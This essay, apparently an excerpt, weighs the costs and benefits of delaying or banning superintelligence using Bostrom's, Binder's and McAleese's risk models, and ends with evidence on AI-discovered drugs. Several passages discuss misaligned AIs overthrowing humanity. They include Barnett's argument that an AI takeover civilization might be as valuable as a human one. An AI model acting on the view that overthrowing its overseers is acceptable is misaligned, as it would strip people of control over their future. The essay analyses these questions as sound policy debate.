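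The 2003 paper also considers someone who cares only about existing people. If none of those people will live to see space settled, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, which Bostrom compares to disasters such as world poverty and disease. But if they have even a 1 percent chance of living long enough to benefit, someone who cares only about them has a strong reason to want speed as well as safety. The 2026 paper develops this argument about existing people, so the two papers are consistent. In a footnote there, Bostrom repeats that very long delays can be best from an impersonal view if they lower existential risk.

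### How much of the future a delay loses

The figure of 10 million years depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the future as a curve of the value humanity produces at each moment, so the total value is the area under the curve. Removing one percentage point of extinction risk saves about 1 percent of that area. If the curve is level, this is worth the same as 1 percent of humanity's remaining years.

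Ord notes that Earth should remain habitable for about a billion more years. If humanity lasts that long, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth about 10 million years of delay, which is Bostrom's figure. If humanity lasts a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species, one point is worth about 10,000 years of delay. If it lasts only a thousand years, one point is worth ten years. The argument for safety therefore depends on humanity having a long future, but not on people spreading through the galaxies.

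A delay might not even lose a year, because it might also postpone humanity's end. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by the research organization Forethought, Ord imagines moving all progress forward by one year. If humanity will end on a fixed date, for instance because of an asteroid, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final quality, which is probably much higher. But if progress itself leads to the end, perhaps through an invention that makes extinction almost certain, the end also comes a year sooner, and people skip a year at today's quality without gaining anything.

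A delay reverses these results. If the end date is fixed, a one-year delay makes people repeat a year at today's quality and lose one of the best years. If the end date moves with progress, they gain a year. Ord doesn't say which is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing against progress. He criticizes historians and economists who praise faster progress for mostly ignoring the question.

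A ban would hold back only superintelligence, so how long it is best to wait also depends on the size of the other dangers that superintelligence could end.

### Launch risk against every other extinction risk

The simplest model of this choice is Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom lists among the earlier work on timing. In the model, humanity has a constant yearly chance, λ, of going extinct from other causes. A superintelligence that works as intended permanently ends those dangers, and one that fails kills everyone. The aim is to maximize humanity's chance of reaching the good outcome, regardless of what happens to people before then.

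If the risk at launch after t years is p(t), humanity's chance of success is:

- e^(−λt) × (1 − p(t))

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. People should keep waiting while another year of safety work raises the second factor by a larger proportion than λ, the yearly background risk. For example, if the launch risk is 20 percent, a year that cuts it by a tenth raises the chance of a good launch from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent. A background risk of 0.1 percent a year lowers the chance of surviving the wait by only 0.1 percent.

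If the launch risk falls at the continuous rate r, as in Bostrom's model, people should launch when it reaches:

- λ ÷ (λ + r)

If a successful launch gives people now alive endless life, Bostrom's rule for them has the same form as the rule for humanity, but it uses a person's yearly chance of dying instead of humanity's chance of going extinct. He puts a person's chance at 2.5 percent. Humanity's is probably far lower, so the rule for humanity supports a much longer wait.

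The size of the difference is calculated here from the two rules. With a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year and 10 percent yearly safety progress, humanity's chance of survival is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to about 0.9 percent. From a starting risk of 20 percent, that takes about 29 years. Bostrom's basic model would have people launch after eight months, at a risk of 18.6 percent. (Using the death rate that people now face, instead of his higher one, lengthens that wait to more than 11 years.)

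In Bostrom's basic model, waiting 29 years instead of eight months to launch superintelligence raises humanity's chance of survival from 81 percent to 96 percent. But it lowers the average remaining life of people now alive from about 1,120 years to 690, and about half of them would die before the launch.

The best wait is shorter when the background risk is higher. The table, also calculated here, keeps safety progress at 10 percent a year.

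| Yearly extinction risk from other causes | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.03% | 62 years | 71 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| 0.5% | 4.5% | 14 years | 23 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years | 17 years |
| 2.5% | 19.2% | 5 months | 9 years |

The two views differ even more when safety improves slowly. With 1 percent progress a year and a starting risk of 20 percent, the best choice under Bostrom's basic model is to launch at once. Under the survival rule, with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, it is to wait 79 years. But waiting that long raises humanity's chance of survival only from 80 percent to 84 percent.

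When a launch is already fairly safe, a long wait may achieve nothing. In one of Matthew Barnett's examples, a ten-year pause cuts the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, while about 680 million people die. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the pause wouldn't improve humanity's chance of survival either, because ten more years of exposure to other dangers would add about as much risk as the safety work removed.

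Binder's model also counts against a permanent ban. If the yearly background risk never falls, humanity will eventually go extinct without superintelligence, so a launch with any chance of success is better than never launching. If the risk from launching stayed at 20 percent forever, launching at once would be best. Even if safety work eventually removed that risk, waiting more than 223 years would be worse than launching immediately, because background dangers alone would by then have lowered the chance of survival below 80 percent. This argument would be weaker if people could reduce those dangers by other means, such as better vaccines or arms control.

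A government might accept more risk than would be good for humanity, because a war could destroy its country without ending the species. A government that expected a 1 percent chance each year of its country being destroyed would launch superintelligence once the risk fell to 8.7 percent, about nine times the best level for humanity. A new safety technique could then do harm. If it cut the launch risk from 12 percent to 8, the government would launch immediately, though humanity would do better to wait. But without the technique, ordinary safety progress would have led the government to launch about three years later anyway, at a slightly higher risk. The technique therefore does harm only if something would have stopped that later launch.

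### How dangerous is the world without superintelligence?

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, tries to estimate both sides of the trade-off. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point, so alignment would take fifty years to solve. He considers both numbers very uncertain but thinks they need only be accurate to within a factor of ten, because the other risks differ from them by much more.

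McAleese takes his estimates of those other risks from Ord's book *The Precipice*, which gives nuclear war and climate change each about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century, and all natural dangers together about 1 in 10,000. Other environmental damage and pandemics bring the total to roughly 0.003 percent a year, about 1/300 of the reduction in risk he expects from a year of alignment research. If these were the only other dangers, he writes, people could delay superintelligence by 1,000 years without adding much risk.

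Future technologies are a stronger reason to hurry. *The Precipice* estimates a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe this century, with similar odds for dangers nobody has foreseen. Including a smaller group of other technologies, McAleese puts the total at about 8 percent. Spread evenly over a century, that is a little under 0.1 percent a year, so the 29-year wait is a reasonable illustration of what these estimates imply.

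The danger may not be spread evenly over time, though. Suppose an 8 percent risk will arrive all at once in fifteen years, when some new biological technique becomes easy to use, and that superintelligence could prevent it. If the risk of launching starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people who launched just before the danger arrived would have a 95.9 percent chance of success. If they waited until afterward, their chance could not exceed 92 percent. A danger expected at a known date can therefore justify a much earlier launch than the same danger spread over a century.

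McAleese doubts that this justifies speeding up AI, since doing so would leave less time for alignment research. He prefers what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and advancing protective ones. If governments restricted the most dangerous biological research and improved their defenses against pandemics, they could delay superintelligence at less risk. This would take much international cooperation, which a war between major powers could destroy.

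On McAleese's numbers, a delay of decades looks good for humanity. If the AI risk falls by one percentage point each year, people should launch before it reaches zero only if the background risk exceeds 1 percent a year. But he thinks a delay of hundreds of years would probably be unwise, because alignment research would bring smaller gains over time while other dangerous technologies continued to appear.

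### Discounting the distant future

These long waits depend on counting a good life equally whenever it occurs. If the world after a successful launch would be vastly better than today's, a discount rate has the same effect as a higher background risk, because each year of delay makes the good outcome count for less. With 10 percent safety progress and a 0.1 percent background risk, discounting at 1 percent a year shortens the wait from 29 years to about seven. At a 3 percent discount rate, people facing a 20 percent risk should launch immediately.

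Ord rejects discounting of this kind. He denies that a person's well-being matters less merely because it comes later, though he accepts that an extra dollar may do less good in a richer future and that a benefit is worth less if people may not survive to enjoy it. He cites experiments in which people cared little about when a benefit would come if it went to someone else, such as a member of a future generation. At a 3 percent rate, a death 1,000 years from now would also count for less than a trillionth of a death today, a consequence few people would accept.

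### What if AI replaced humanity?

In Binder's model, a failed launch ends everything valuable. Barnett objects that misaligned AIs, unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, might replace humanity with their own civilization and spread through space. He argues that a utilitarian who claims to care about all beings that can feel or have preferences should count those AIs too. He concludes that the usual argument for delay, as he has heard it from effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can), depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

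He compares AI replacing humans to one human generation replacing the next. He still calls human extinction a terrible outcome for the people it would kill. But those people are the ones now alive, and he thinks their interests favor speed if the risk is fairly low, for example below 15 percent.

To test whether people care about the species itself, Barnett imagines two futures. In one, everyone alive enjoys a century of utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and new humans take their place. He expects most people to prefer the first, and they probably would, but it is also far better for everyone now alive. The choice shows that people wouldn't sacrifice everything to preserve humanity, but not whether they would accept a delay of ten or thirty years.

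Barnett's objection is consistent with Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth and so would include AIs that people built. A takeover by AIs that went on to live rich and happy lives might not count as an existential catastrophe. A takeover would count if the AIs had no experiences, or if they used the stars for some purpose with no value.

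Barnett's online critics said he had not shown that a civilization of AIs would be comparable in value to a human one. Humans certainly have experiences that matter, but nobody knows whether AIs will. The critics also expected AIs to care about different things than humans do. Children share their parents' biology and much of their culture, so each generation keeps many of the last one's values, but an AI that had escaped human control might keep very few. Barnett replied that developers will shape AIs with human writing and feedback. He added that, with so little evidence, an AI civilization could turn out better or worse than a human one.

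After a successful launch, people could create AIs with good lives, and those AIs might eventually outnumber humans. An impartial utilitarian therefore has to compare a future that people helped choose with one chosen by AIs that overthrew them, rather than simply comparing humans with AIs. Barnett's uncertainty about what AIs that overthrew people would value is a reason to treat the two futures as equally good only if the chance of a better future balances the chance of a worse one.

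Binder's rule can be used to estimate how close in value a takeover future and a successful one would have to be for waiting to stop being worthwhile. Suppose the expected value of a future after an AI takeover is a fraction k of the value after a successful launch. A takeover then destroys only 1 − k of the value, so the launch threshold rises from 0.94 percent to 0.94 percent divided by 1 − k. With a starting risk of 20 percent, 10 percent safety progress and a 0.1 percent background risk, the best wait is still 22 years if the takeover future is half as good, and about seven years if it is nine-tenths as good. Launching immediately is best only if the takeover future is more than about 95 percent as good. If the AIs would instead cause so much suffering that their future was as bad as the successful one was good, the best wait would be about 36 years.

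## The reply from those who favor a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a ban is better even for the sick and dying people whom others want to save by hurrying, so their reply does not depend on the interests of future generations. Yudkowsky spent several years trying to speed up AI before he concluded that alignment takes separate work. He accepts that delay would otherwise lead to deaths, but writes that a superintelligence built now "kills exactly the same people". If he is right, a cancer patient would lose nothing from the delay and would gain whatever time the cancer left them.

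On this reply, the expected number of lives lost to delay falls as the risk of catastrophe rises. At a 95 percent risk, the expected loss from a year's delay falls from 62 million lives to 3.1 million, and the delay would be expected to save as many lives as it loses if it lowered the risk by 0.04 percentage points. At a 99 percent risk, the expected loss is 620,000 lives.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the choice between gambling on superintelligence now and never having it. They say that people can have its benefits later if they take the time to build it properly, so a ban only postpones those benefits. That is true for humanity as a whole, but someone who dies twenty years into a ban loses them for good, unless medicine can one day revive the dead. For most people who are eighty, "now or never" is close to the truth, and the case for making them wait depends almost entirely on how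 likely launching superintelligence is to kill them.

### What near-certain catastrophe does to the models

Bostrom claims that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, even on "highly pessimistic" assumptions about the risk. This holds in his model at a 95 percent risk, where people would live another 70 years on average after an immediate launch, compared with 40 if superintelligence were never launched. At a 99 percent risk, an immediate launch would give them only 14, and if safety work could not lower that risk, the best choice would be never to launch.

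The table shows the best wait in Bostrom's model from a starting risk of 99 percent. The risks at launch follow from his formulas.

| Yearly safety progress | Best wait | Risk at launch | Best wait with 3% discounting | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | never launch | – | never launch | – |
| 0.1% | 58 years | 93% | 825 years | 43% |
| 1% | 36 years | 69% | 97 years | 37% |
| 10% | 16 years | 19% | 18 years | 15% |
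| 50% | 4.9 years | 3% | 4.9 years | 3% |

The two sides disagree mostly about the numbers that go into Bostrom's model. Someone who thinks that catastrophe is nearly certain and that safety work is slow can accept his method and still want a ban lasting decades. Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to argue on his terms, and say they would prefer the alternatives to a launch "even if we only cared about the welfare of the sick and dying".

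The disagreement is not only about numbers, though. If safety improves by 1 percent a year and nobody discounts the future, people in the model wait 36 years and then launch at a 69 percent risk, because by then they are dying faster than the risk is falling. No supporter of MIRI's agreement would lift it at that point, since one condition its drafters suggest is that experts agree the methods would work. An advocate of waiting until a launch is nearly safe has to count later generations as well, or expect research to go much faster during the halt.

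The two sides also disagree about the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects once the system exists. He calculates that if AGI were ready today, with a 99 percent risk and 5 percent progress after the burst, the best pause would be only 6.3 years. The burst alone would cut the risk to about 52 percent in 1.3 years, and people would launch once it fell to about 40 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It site that nobody is remotely close to being able to harness a superintelligence. If they are right, researchers might learn little from a finished system in 1.3 years, and would be in great danger while studying it.

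The "same people" reply is much weaker at lower risks. At 20 percent, a launch would probably save the people who die during a delay, and the reply reduces the loss by only a fifth. Waiting may still be right, but only if safety work is fast. With the actual death rate of about 0.75 percent a year and safety progress of 10 percent, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model is about five years if the risk starts at 10 percent and eleven if it starts at 20 percent. With 1 percent progress, the best wait is zero in both cases. An advocate of a ban who believes the risk is 10 or 20 percent could therefore defend a halt of five or ten years, but not eighty, on behalf of people now alive.

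Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this. If superintelligence had a 95 percent chance of making its builder rich and powerful and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, they write, some state might be "reckless enough to try it". They answer that the evidence doesn't support such odds. Yudkowsky also sets aside readers who don't believe that a rogue superintelligence would kill us. He calls it madness to accept that it probably would and gamble anyway, like jumping off a cliff because the altitude is uncomfortable. But a reader who puts the risk at 15 percent belongs to neither group, and the comparison doesn't settle the question for them.

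Haggstrom, who also favors restraint, objects to Bostrom's method itself. He thinks the calculation leaves out most of what people care about, including what happens after they die.

### Keeping the choice open

Another argument for waiting, which applies even when the risk is moderate, is that people can end a mistaken delay but can't undo a mistaken launch. In a 2023 interview, Bostrom worried that fear of AI might stop humanity from ever building AGI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the interview in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, where a commenter replied that humanity would have a thousand years to correct too much caution and no chance to correct too little. MIRI's Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes there, called the danger of too much caution real but far smaller.

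The asymmetry is weaker for people now alive. At the present death rate, an unnecessary ten-year delay could cause up to 620 million deaths, and ending the ban would not bring those people back. A catastrophe would kill about thirteen times as many. But after an eighty-year delay, almost everyone alive at the start would have died, so for them the delay would be almost as irreversible as a catastrophe.

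Waiting also has what economists call "option value", because it keeps the choice open and lets people act on what they learn. Suppose present methods have a 20 percent chance of producing a superintelligence that kills everyone, and are otherwise safe. Suppose also that a successful launch today is worth 100, life without superintelligence is worth 30, and extinction is worth zero. Launching today then has an expected value of 80.

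Now suppose people wait while researchers find out which kind of system the methods would produce, and that the delay lowers the value of a successful launch to 95. If the methods are safe, people launch. If they are deadly, people cancel the launch and keep the 30. Waiting is worth:

- (0.8 × 95) + (0.2 × 30) = 82

Waiting is slightly better than launching, even though the research made nothing safer. If people had fixed the launch date in advance and ignored the findings, waiting would have been worth only 76. Being able to cancel adds the other 6 points. If the research also showed how to repair the deadly design, and people could then launch it for a value of 80, waiting would be worth 92.

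The result depends on good evidence. If the research exposed only half of the deadly systems, waiting would be worth 79, and launching at once would be better. The result also depends on how good life is without superintelligence, because information is most valuable to people who think they already have a lot to lose. In Bostrom's basic model, an ordinary life is 40 years, compared with 1,400 with superintelligence, so it is worth about 3 on this scale. Canceling then saves people from extinction but leaves them with little by comparison, and waiting is worth about 77. With 3 percent discounting, an ordinary life is worth about 56, and waiting is worth about 87.

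### Would the ban ever end?

The option to launch later is worth nothing if the ban can never be lifted. In the example with a 20 percent risk, a 10 percent chance that the ban became permanent would lower the value of waiting from 82 to about 77, which is less than the value of launching today. The table shows how high a chance of a permanent ban would be acceptable at other levels of risk, with everything else unchanged.

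| Risk of launching today | Value of launching today | Value of waiting, if the ban ends | Acceptable chance that the ban is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 88.5 | none |
| 20% | 80 | 82 | up to 4% |
| 50% | 50 | 62.5 | up to 38% |
| 80% | 20 | 43 | any |

Supporting a ban therefore requires some confidence that it would end, unless one thinks that launching superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

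Bostrom fears that a ban would become permanent, partly because a popular movement could create a stigma and no country would be continuing the work. He also thinks the people in charge might always prefer to wait a little longer. He compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time a launch date arrives, they think "not today".

This could happen even if everyone was rational. If the decision always belongs to people who are neither very old nor very sick, a wait of several decades may suit them. By the time it ends, younger people with their own reasons to wait will have taken over. Bostrom expects competition between countries and companies to prevent this in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant power, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. The council in MIRI's agreement would be such a body. But the leaders of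 powerful countries are often old. In late 2026 Donald Trump was 80 and Xi Jinping 73, and by Bostrom's reasoning both had a personal interest in hurrying.

In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a commenter suspected that people who reran his model every year would be told to wait just as long each time and would never launch. In the basic model they would launch, because safety work lowers the risk each year. But if new reasons for alarm kept their risk estimate at 50 percent, while they still expected safety work to lower it by 10 percent a year, the best wait would be 9.4 years each time.

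Mowshowitz is skeptical that any such arrangement could last. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard* he puts the chance that humanity never builds AGI at more than 1 percent but probably less than 10, assuming that AGI is not too difficult and civilization survives the next few decades. He thinks it would be extremely hard to get every country to stop, and just as hard to keep them stopped. He also complains that opponents of regulation switch between saying that nobody can stop AI and warning that people might stop it forever. His estimate includes futures in which governments never agree on a ban, so the chance that a ban would last forever once the United States and China were enforcing it could be much higher.

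Advocates of a ban can point to the regular reviews and the conditions for lifting the ban in their proposals, which give opponents repeated chances to argue for ending it. But because MIRI's draft treaty requires every party to accept a change, one cautious government could keep the ban in force. With a fixed expiry date, the ban would end unless governments renewed it, but one reckless government might then be able to end it too early. An expiry date also wouldn't guarantee that the ban was temporary. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial twenty-five years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

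Those members could keep nuclear power, but a ban on superintelligence would deny people something many of them wanted. Patients, investors and armies would all press for an end to it, and the pressure would grow as evidence of safety accumulated. One commenter on Bostrom's paper expected governments to lift a global pause when they agreed either that superintelligence was safe or that the risk was worth taking. This pressure is probably the best reason to think a ban would end, but it is also a reason to fear that the ban would end too soon. The enforcement needed to prevent that could also keep the ban in place too long.

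People who count future generations should also worry that a ban could become permanent, since that could limit humanity's future almost as much as extinction would. Suppose a ban would cut the risk of extinction from an eventual launch from 20 percent to 5, and that a permanent ban is as bad as extinction. The ban is then worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 16 percent. Mowshowitz considers a permanent ban tragic but far less tragic than everyone dying. To avoid one, he would accept a risk of extinction above 2 percent but far below 50. This implies that he thinks a future without superintelligence is worth more than half as much as one in which superintelligence goes well.

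### What advocates offer people who would die waiting

Yudkowsky names three alternatives for people who are sick now: ordinary biomedical research, such as gene therapy and cancer vaccines; narrow AI that speeds up this research; and brain preservation. Only preservation could help someone who died before a cure arrived. Soon after the heart stopped, technicians would deep-cool the brain (cryonics) or treat it with chemical fixatives, in the hope that later medicine could revive the person. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to make people immortal could almost surely restore someone from a well-preserved brain. He also recommends preservation to people who would risk everyone's life for a chance at their own immortality, a choice he calls villainy.

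He claims that preservation offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence, and Bostrom's figures can be used to check this. Suppose a ban outlasts a person who has 40 years left, and preservation gives that person a 5 percent chance of waking to another 1,400. That person would live another 110 years on average, compared with 70 for an immediate launch at a 95 percent risk. But at a 20 percent risk, a launch gives 1,120 years, and preservation would need a 77 percent chance of success to match it. Preservation also works only if somebody eventually develops the technology to revive people.

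If many of the dead could be revived, far fewer people would miss out on superintelligence by dying during a wait. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 20 percent risk and 10 percent yearly safety progress, the best wait is eight months. Adding revival raises it to about seven years if half of those who died could be revived, but only to about thirteen months if one in twenty could.

Bostrom's paper does not mention cryonics, but he was asked about it in the discussion of the paper. He agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal delay. He also saw a fair chance that preservation methods have been good enough for decades. But hardly anyone signs up, partly because preserved people would lose their place in the society they knew. At current sign-up rates, preservation would save almost none of the people who died during a ban, although a government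 that imposed a ban could pay for preservation, which might lead more people to sign up.

Bostrom thought people would accept longevity treatments more readily, but said research had been slow and the treatments might cost too much to help most of the world. He hoped AI short of superintelligence would speed up the research, and saw this as another reason to pause late rather than early. A critic in the same discussion complained that Bostrom admits a breakthrough against aging could justify a much longer wait but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom's main tables assume there won't be one.

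Both alternatives also require a functioning civilization in the meantime. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill a large share of the people now alive without ending humanity, and could destroy the facilities preserving others. Another participant thought a global pause was feasible but doubted that institutions could run projects such as cryonics or human enhancement for decades without some catastrophe. Bostrom said that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, he would expect their own interests to favor much slower, more cautious AI development.

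Human enhancement, by contrast, is mainly a way to end the ban. In a footnote, Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world safely to superintelligence. Supporters of enhancement in the online discussion also hoped that smarter researchers would extend lives and solve alignment. But if the engineering had to begin with embryos, the first geniuses would need at least twenty years to grow up and train. At the present death rate, more than 1.2 billion people would die before they started work.

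## How much sooner would medicine advance, and does it need superintelligence?

A death during a ban counts against the ban only if superintelligence would have prevented it and nothing else would have. The number of such deaths depends on how fast medicine would advance with and without superintelligence. The boldest detailed forecast is in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that AI will bring in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology and medicine that human researchers would have made in the next 50 to 100.

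The 5 to 10 years begin once there is what he calls "powerful AI". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. MIRI's limits on computation would almost certainly prevent anyone from building such a system.

Amodei doesn't think intelligence can speed up everything. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and researchers can't answer some questions without data that nobody has collected. Living bodies are hard to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. But he thinks that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR gene editing, and he believes better researchers could make them ten times as often.

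As evidence, he notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. He also notes that many of the discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AIs could pursue them in parallel. He is very skeptical that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one, because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

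Amodei calls all of this guesswork. His examples are also all successes, and CRISPR looks overdue partly because we know it worked. Other ideas from the 1980s may have looked just as promising and led nowhere, and even a smarter researcher would have needed experiments to find out which ones worked.

The number of deaths a delay would add depends less on the exact speed-up than one might expect. Suppose ordinary research would cure a disease in 40 years, and superintelligence makes research ten times as fast. A launch today brings the cure in 4 years. A launch a year from now brings it in 4.9 years, because ordinary research has covered one of the 40 years by then. The delay adds nine-tenths of a year of deaths. If superintelligence only doubled the pace of research, the cure would take 20 years with a launch today and 20.5 with a launch a year from now, so the delay would add half a year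 of deaths. With a speed-up of s, each year of delay adds 1 − 1/s years of deaths, provided the ban ends before ordinary research finds the cure.

### Trials, factories and clinics

A new drug normally has to pass three phases of trials in people before a regulator decides whether to approve it. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the FDA's typical figures:

| Phase | People | Main question | Duration | Share that move on |
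|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

At these rates, only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. The trials take roughly two to six years in total, after years of laboratory work and before the regulator's review.

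Amodei blames much of the slowness on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, so researchers need a very large trial to measure the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 in nine months, and he thinks other highly effective drugs could get through in about a year. That is plausible for a vaccine against an infection, since researchers can learn within months whether it works, but much less plausible for a drug that healthy 50-year-olds take to prevent Alzheimer's disease, because few of them would develop it within twenty years even without the drug.

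In Bostrom's basic model, as in the simple count of deaths, the objection to delay would be almost as strong even if slow trials held up cures for a decade. With the risk falling by 10 percent a year, people should launch once it reached 18.6 percent if the death rate dropped on launch day, or 18.5 percent if it dropped ten years later. From a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait would grow from eight months to nine.

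A delay would do less harm if people used the time to speed up the later steps. If governments spent a ten-year ban building trial networks and training doctors, and this cut the lag between launch and cures from ten years to five, patients would get the cures five years late instead of ten.

Problems with delivery can permanently reduce the loss from delay, because some patients would never get the treatment. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis with antibiotics since the 1950s, but the World Health Organization estimates that it still kills more than a million people a year. Malaria kills about 600,000 a year, mostly young children in Africa, though the drugs for an ordinary case cost a few dollars at most. High blood pressure contributes to around ten million deaths a year. The pills for it are among the cheapest in medicine, but only about a fifth of people with the condition keep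 it under control.

Manufacturers also need time to make enough of a new product, and rich countries tend to buy it first. A year after the first Covid-19 vaccines came into use, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Amodei argues that new medicines, unlike many other technologies, generally reach people. Superintelligence might also make poor countries richer and clinics easier to run, which could save many of the people whom existing drugs don't reach. But existing drugs can already cure ordinary tuberculosis. Governments could still prevent deaths from curable diseases under a ban on superintelligence, though their record suggests they won't prevent all of them.

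### What AI had done for medicine by late 2026

By November 2026 the FDA had not given full approval to any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At least two early candidates had failed, one in Phase 1 and one in Phase 2a, a small early version of Phase 2.

The most informative case so far is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Its developers used AI to choose a protein to block, TNIK, and then to design a molecule to block it. In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, they report going from finding the target to naming a drug candidate in roughly 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the usual time for this step at three to five years.

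*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the Phase 2a trial, in which 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, along with their usual medicines. AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* reports that forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml in those on placebo. An improvement of about 80 ml is usually enough to matter to a patient.

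These averages are imprecise because each group had only about 18 patients. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the highest dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for placebo. A rough calculation from those ranges gives a difference between the groups of 119 ml, give or take about 130, which is consistent with the drug having no effect on breathing. The quality-of-life results were mostly inconclusive.

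In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026), the company developing rentosertib, announced that the first patient had entered a Phase 3 trial. The company plans to follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centers for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial if all goes well. Median survival with this disease is also three to four years, so about half of the patients diagnosed when the trial began may die before they can get the drug. AI saved perhaps one and a half to three and a half years early in the project, but the human trials still take years.

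Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is closer to approval. In two Phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo, and the FDA should decide in early 2027. But its discoverers at Nimbus Therapeutics used physics simulations as well as machine learning, and the company's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Psoriasis is also rarely fatal, so the drug would improve lives more than extend them. Another candidate, GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, is in two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each, with results due around the end of 2028.

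Chinese regulators have conditionally approved Mprosevir, a pill for mild to moderate Covid-19. Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that an AI model narrowed more than 100 candidate molecules to nine in days, and six of the nine performed well in tests. The project took three and a half years from discovering the candidate to completing its trials. AI made one step of the search much faster, though chemists had already used another method to reduce 49 billion compounds to that shortlist of more than 100.

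AI could save more lives by choosing drugs that are more likely to work than by finding them sooner. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that biotech companies built around AI advance 45 percent of their drugs beyond Phase 2, compared with 29 percent for the whole industry. If success rates at other stages were the same, these companies would get about one and a half times as many drugs approved from the same number of early trials. But the data are limited, and companies that choose well-understood targets would do better than average even without AI. Singh's *AI in drug discovery* (2026) concludes that AI can speed up early research but has not yet solved the problem of drugs failing in trials.

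### How much longer would people live?

Curing the most common fatal diseases would add fewer years than many people expect. After about age 30, a person's yearly chance of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If medicine halved the risk at every age, people would face the same risk as those eight years younger do now, and would live about eight years longer. Cancer and heart disease each cause about a fifth of deaths in the United States. By the same reasoning, a cure for either would add about two and a half years to the average life, and cures for both would add about six. The gains are limited because a person saved from cancer at 80 is still at high risk of a stroke, dementia or pneumonia.

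In 1990 the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues calculated from American death rates that eliminating all cancer would add a little over 3 years to life expectancy at birth. Eliminating cancer, diabetes and all diseases of the heart and blood vessels would add 15 to 16 years. In 2024 Olshansky and other researchers reported that life expectancy in the longest-lived countries had been rising more slowly since 1990. They thought that no more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men were likely to reach 100 unless medicine could slow aging.

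That leaves open the possibility of a treatment for aging, which Bostrom and Amodei have in mind. Amodei expects AI to help double the human lifespan to about 150. He calls this "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. But he points out that most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially among children. Saving a child from measles may add 70 years of life, compared with five for saving an 85-year-old from heart failure.

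His evidence from animals is more relevant. He writes that existing drugs have increased the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and that some turtles live for 200 years. Animals therefore age at different speeds, and drugs can change that speed in some of them. No trial has yet shown that a drug makes people live longer by slowing their aging.

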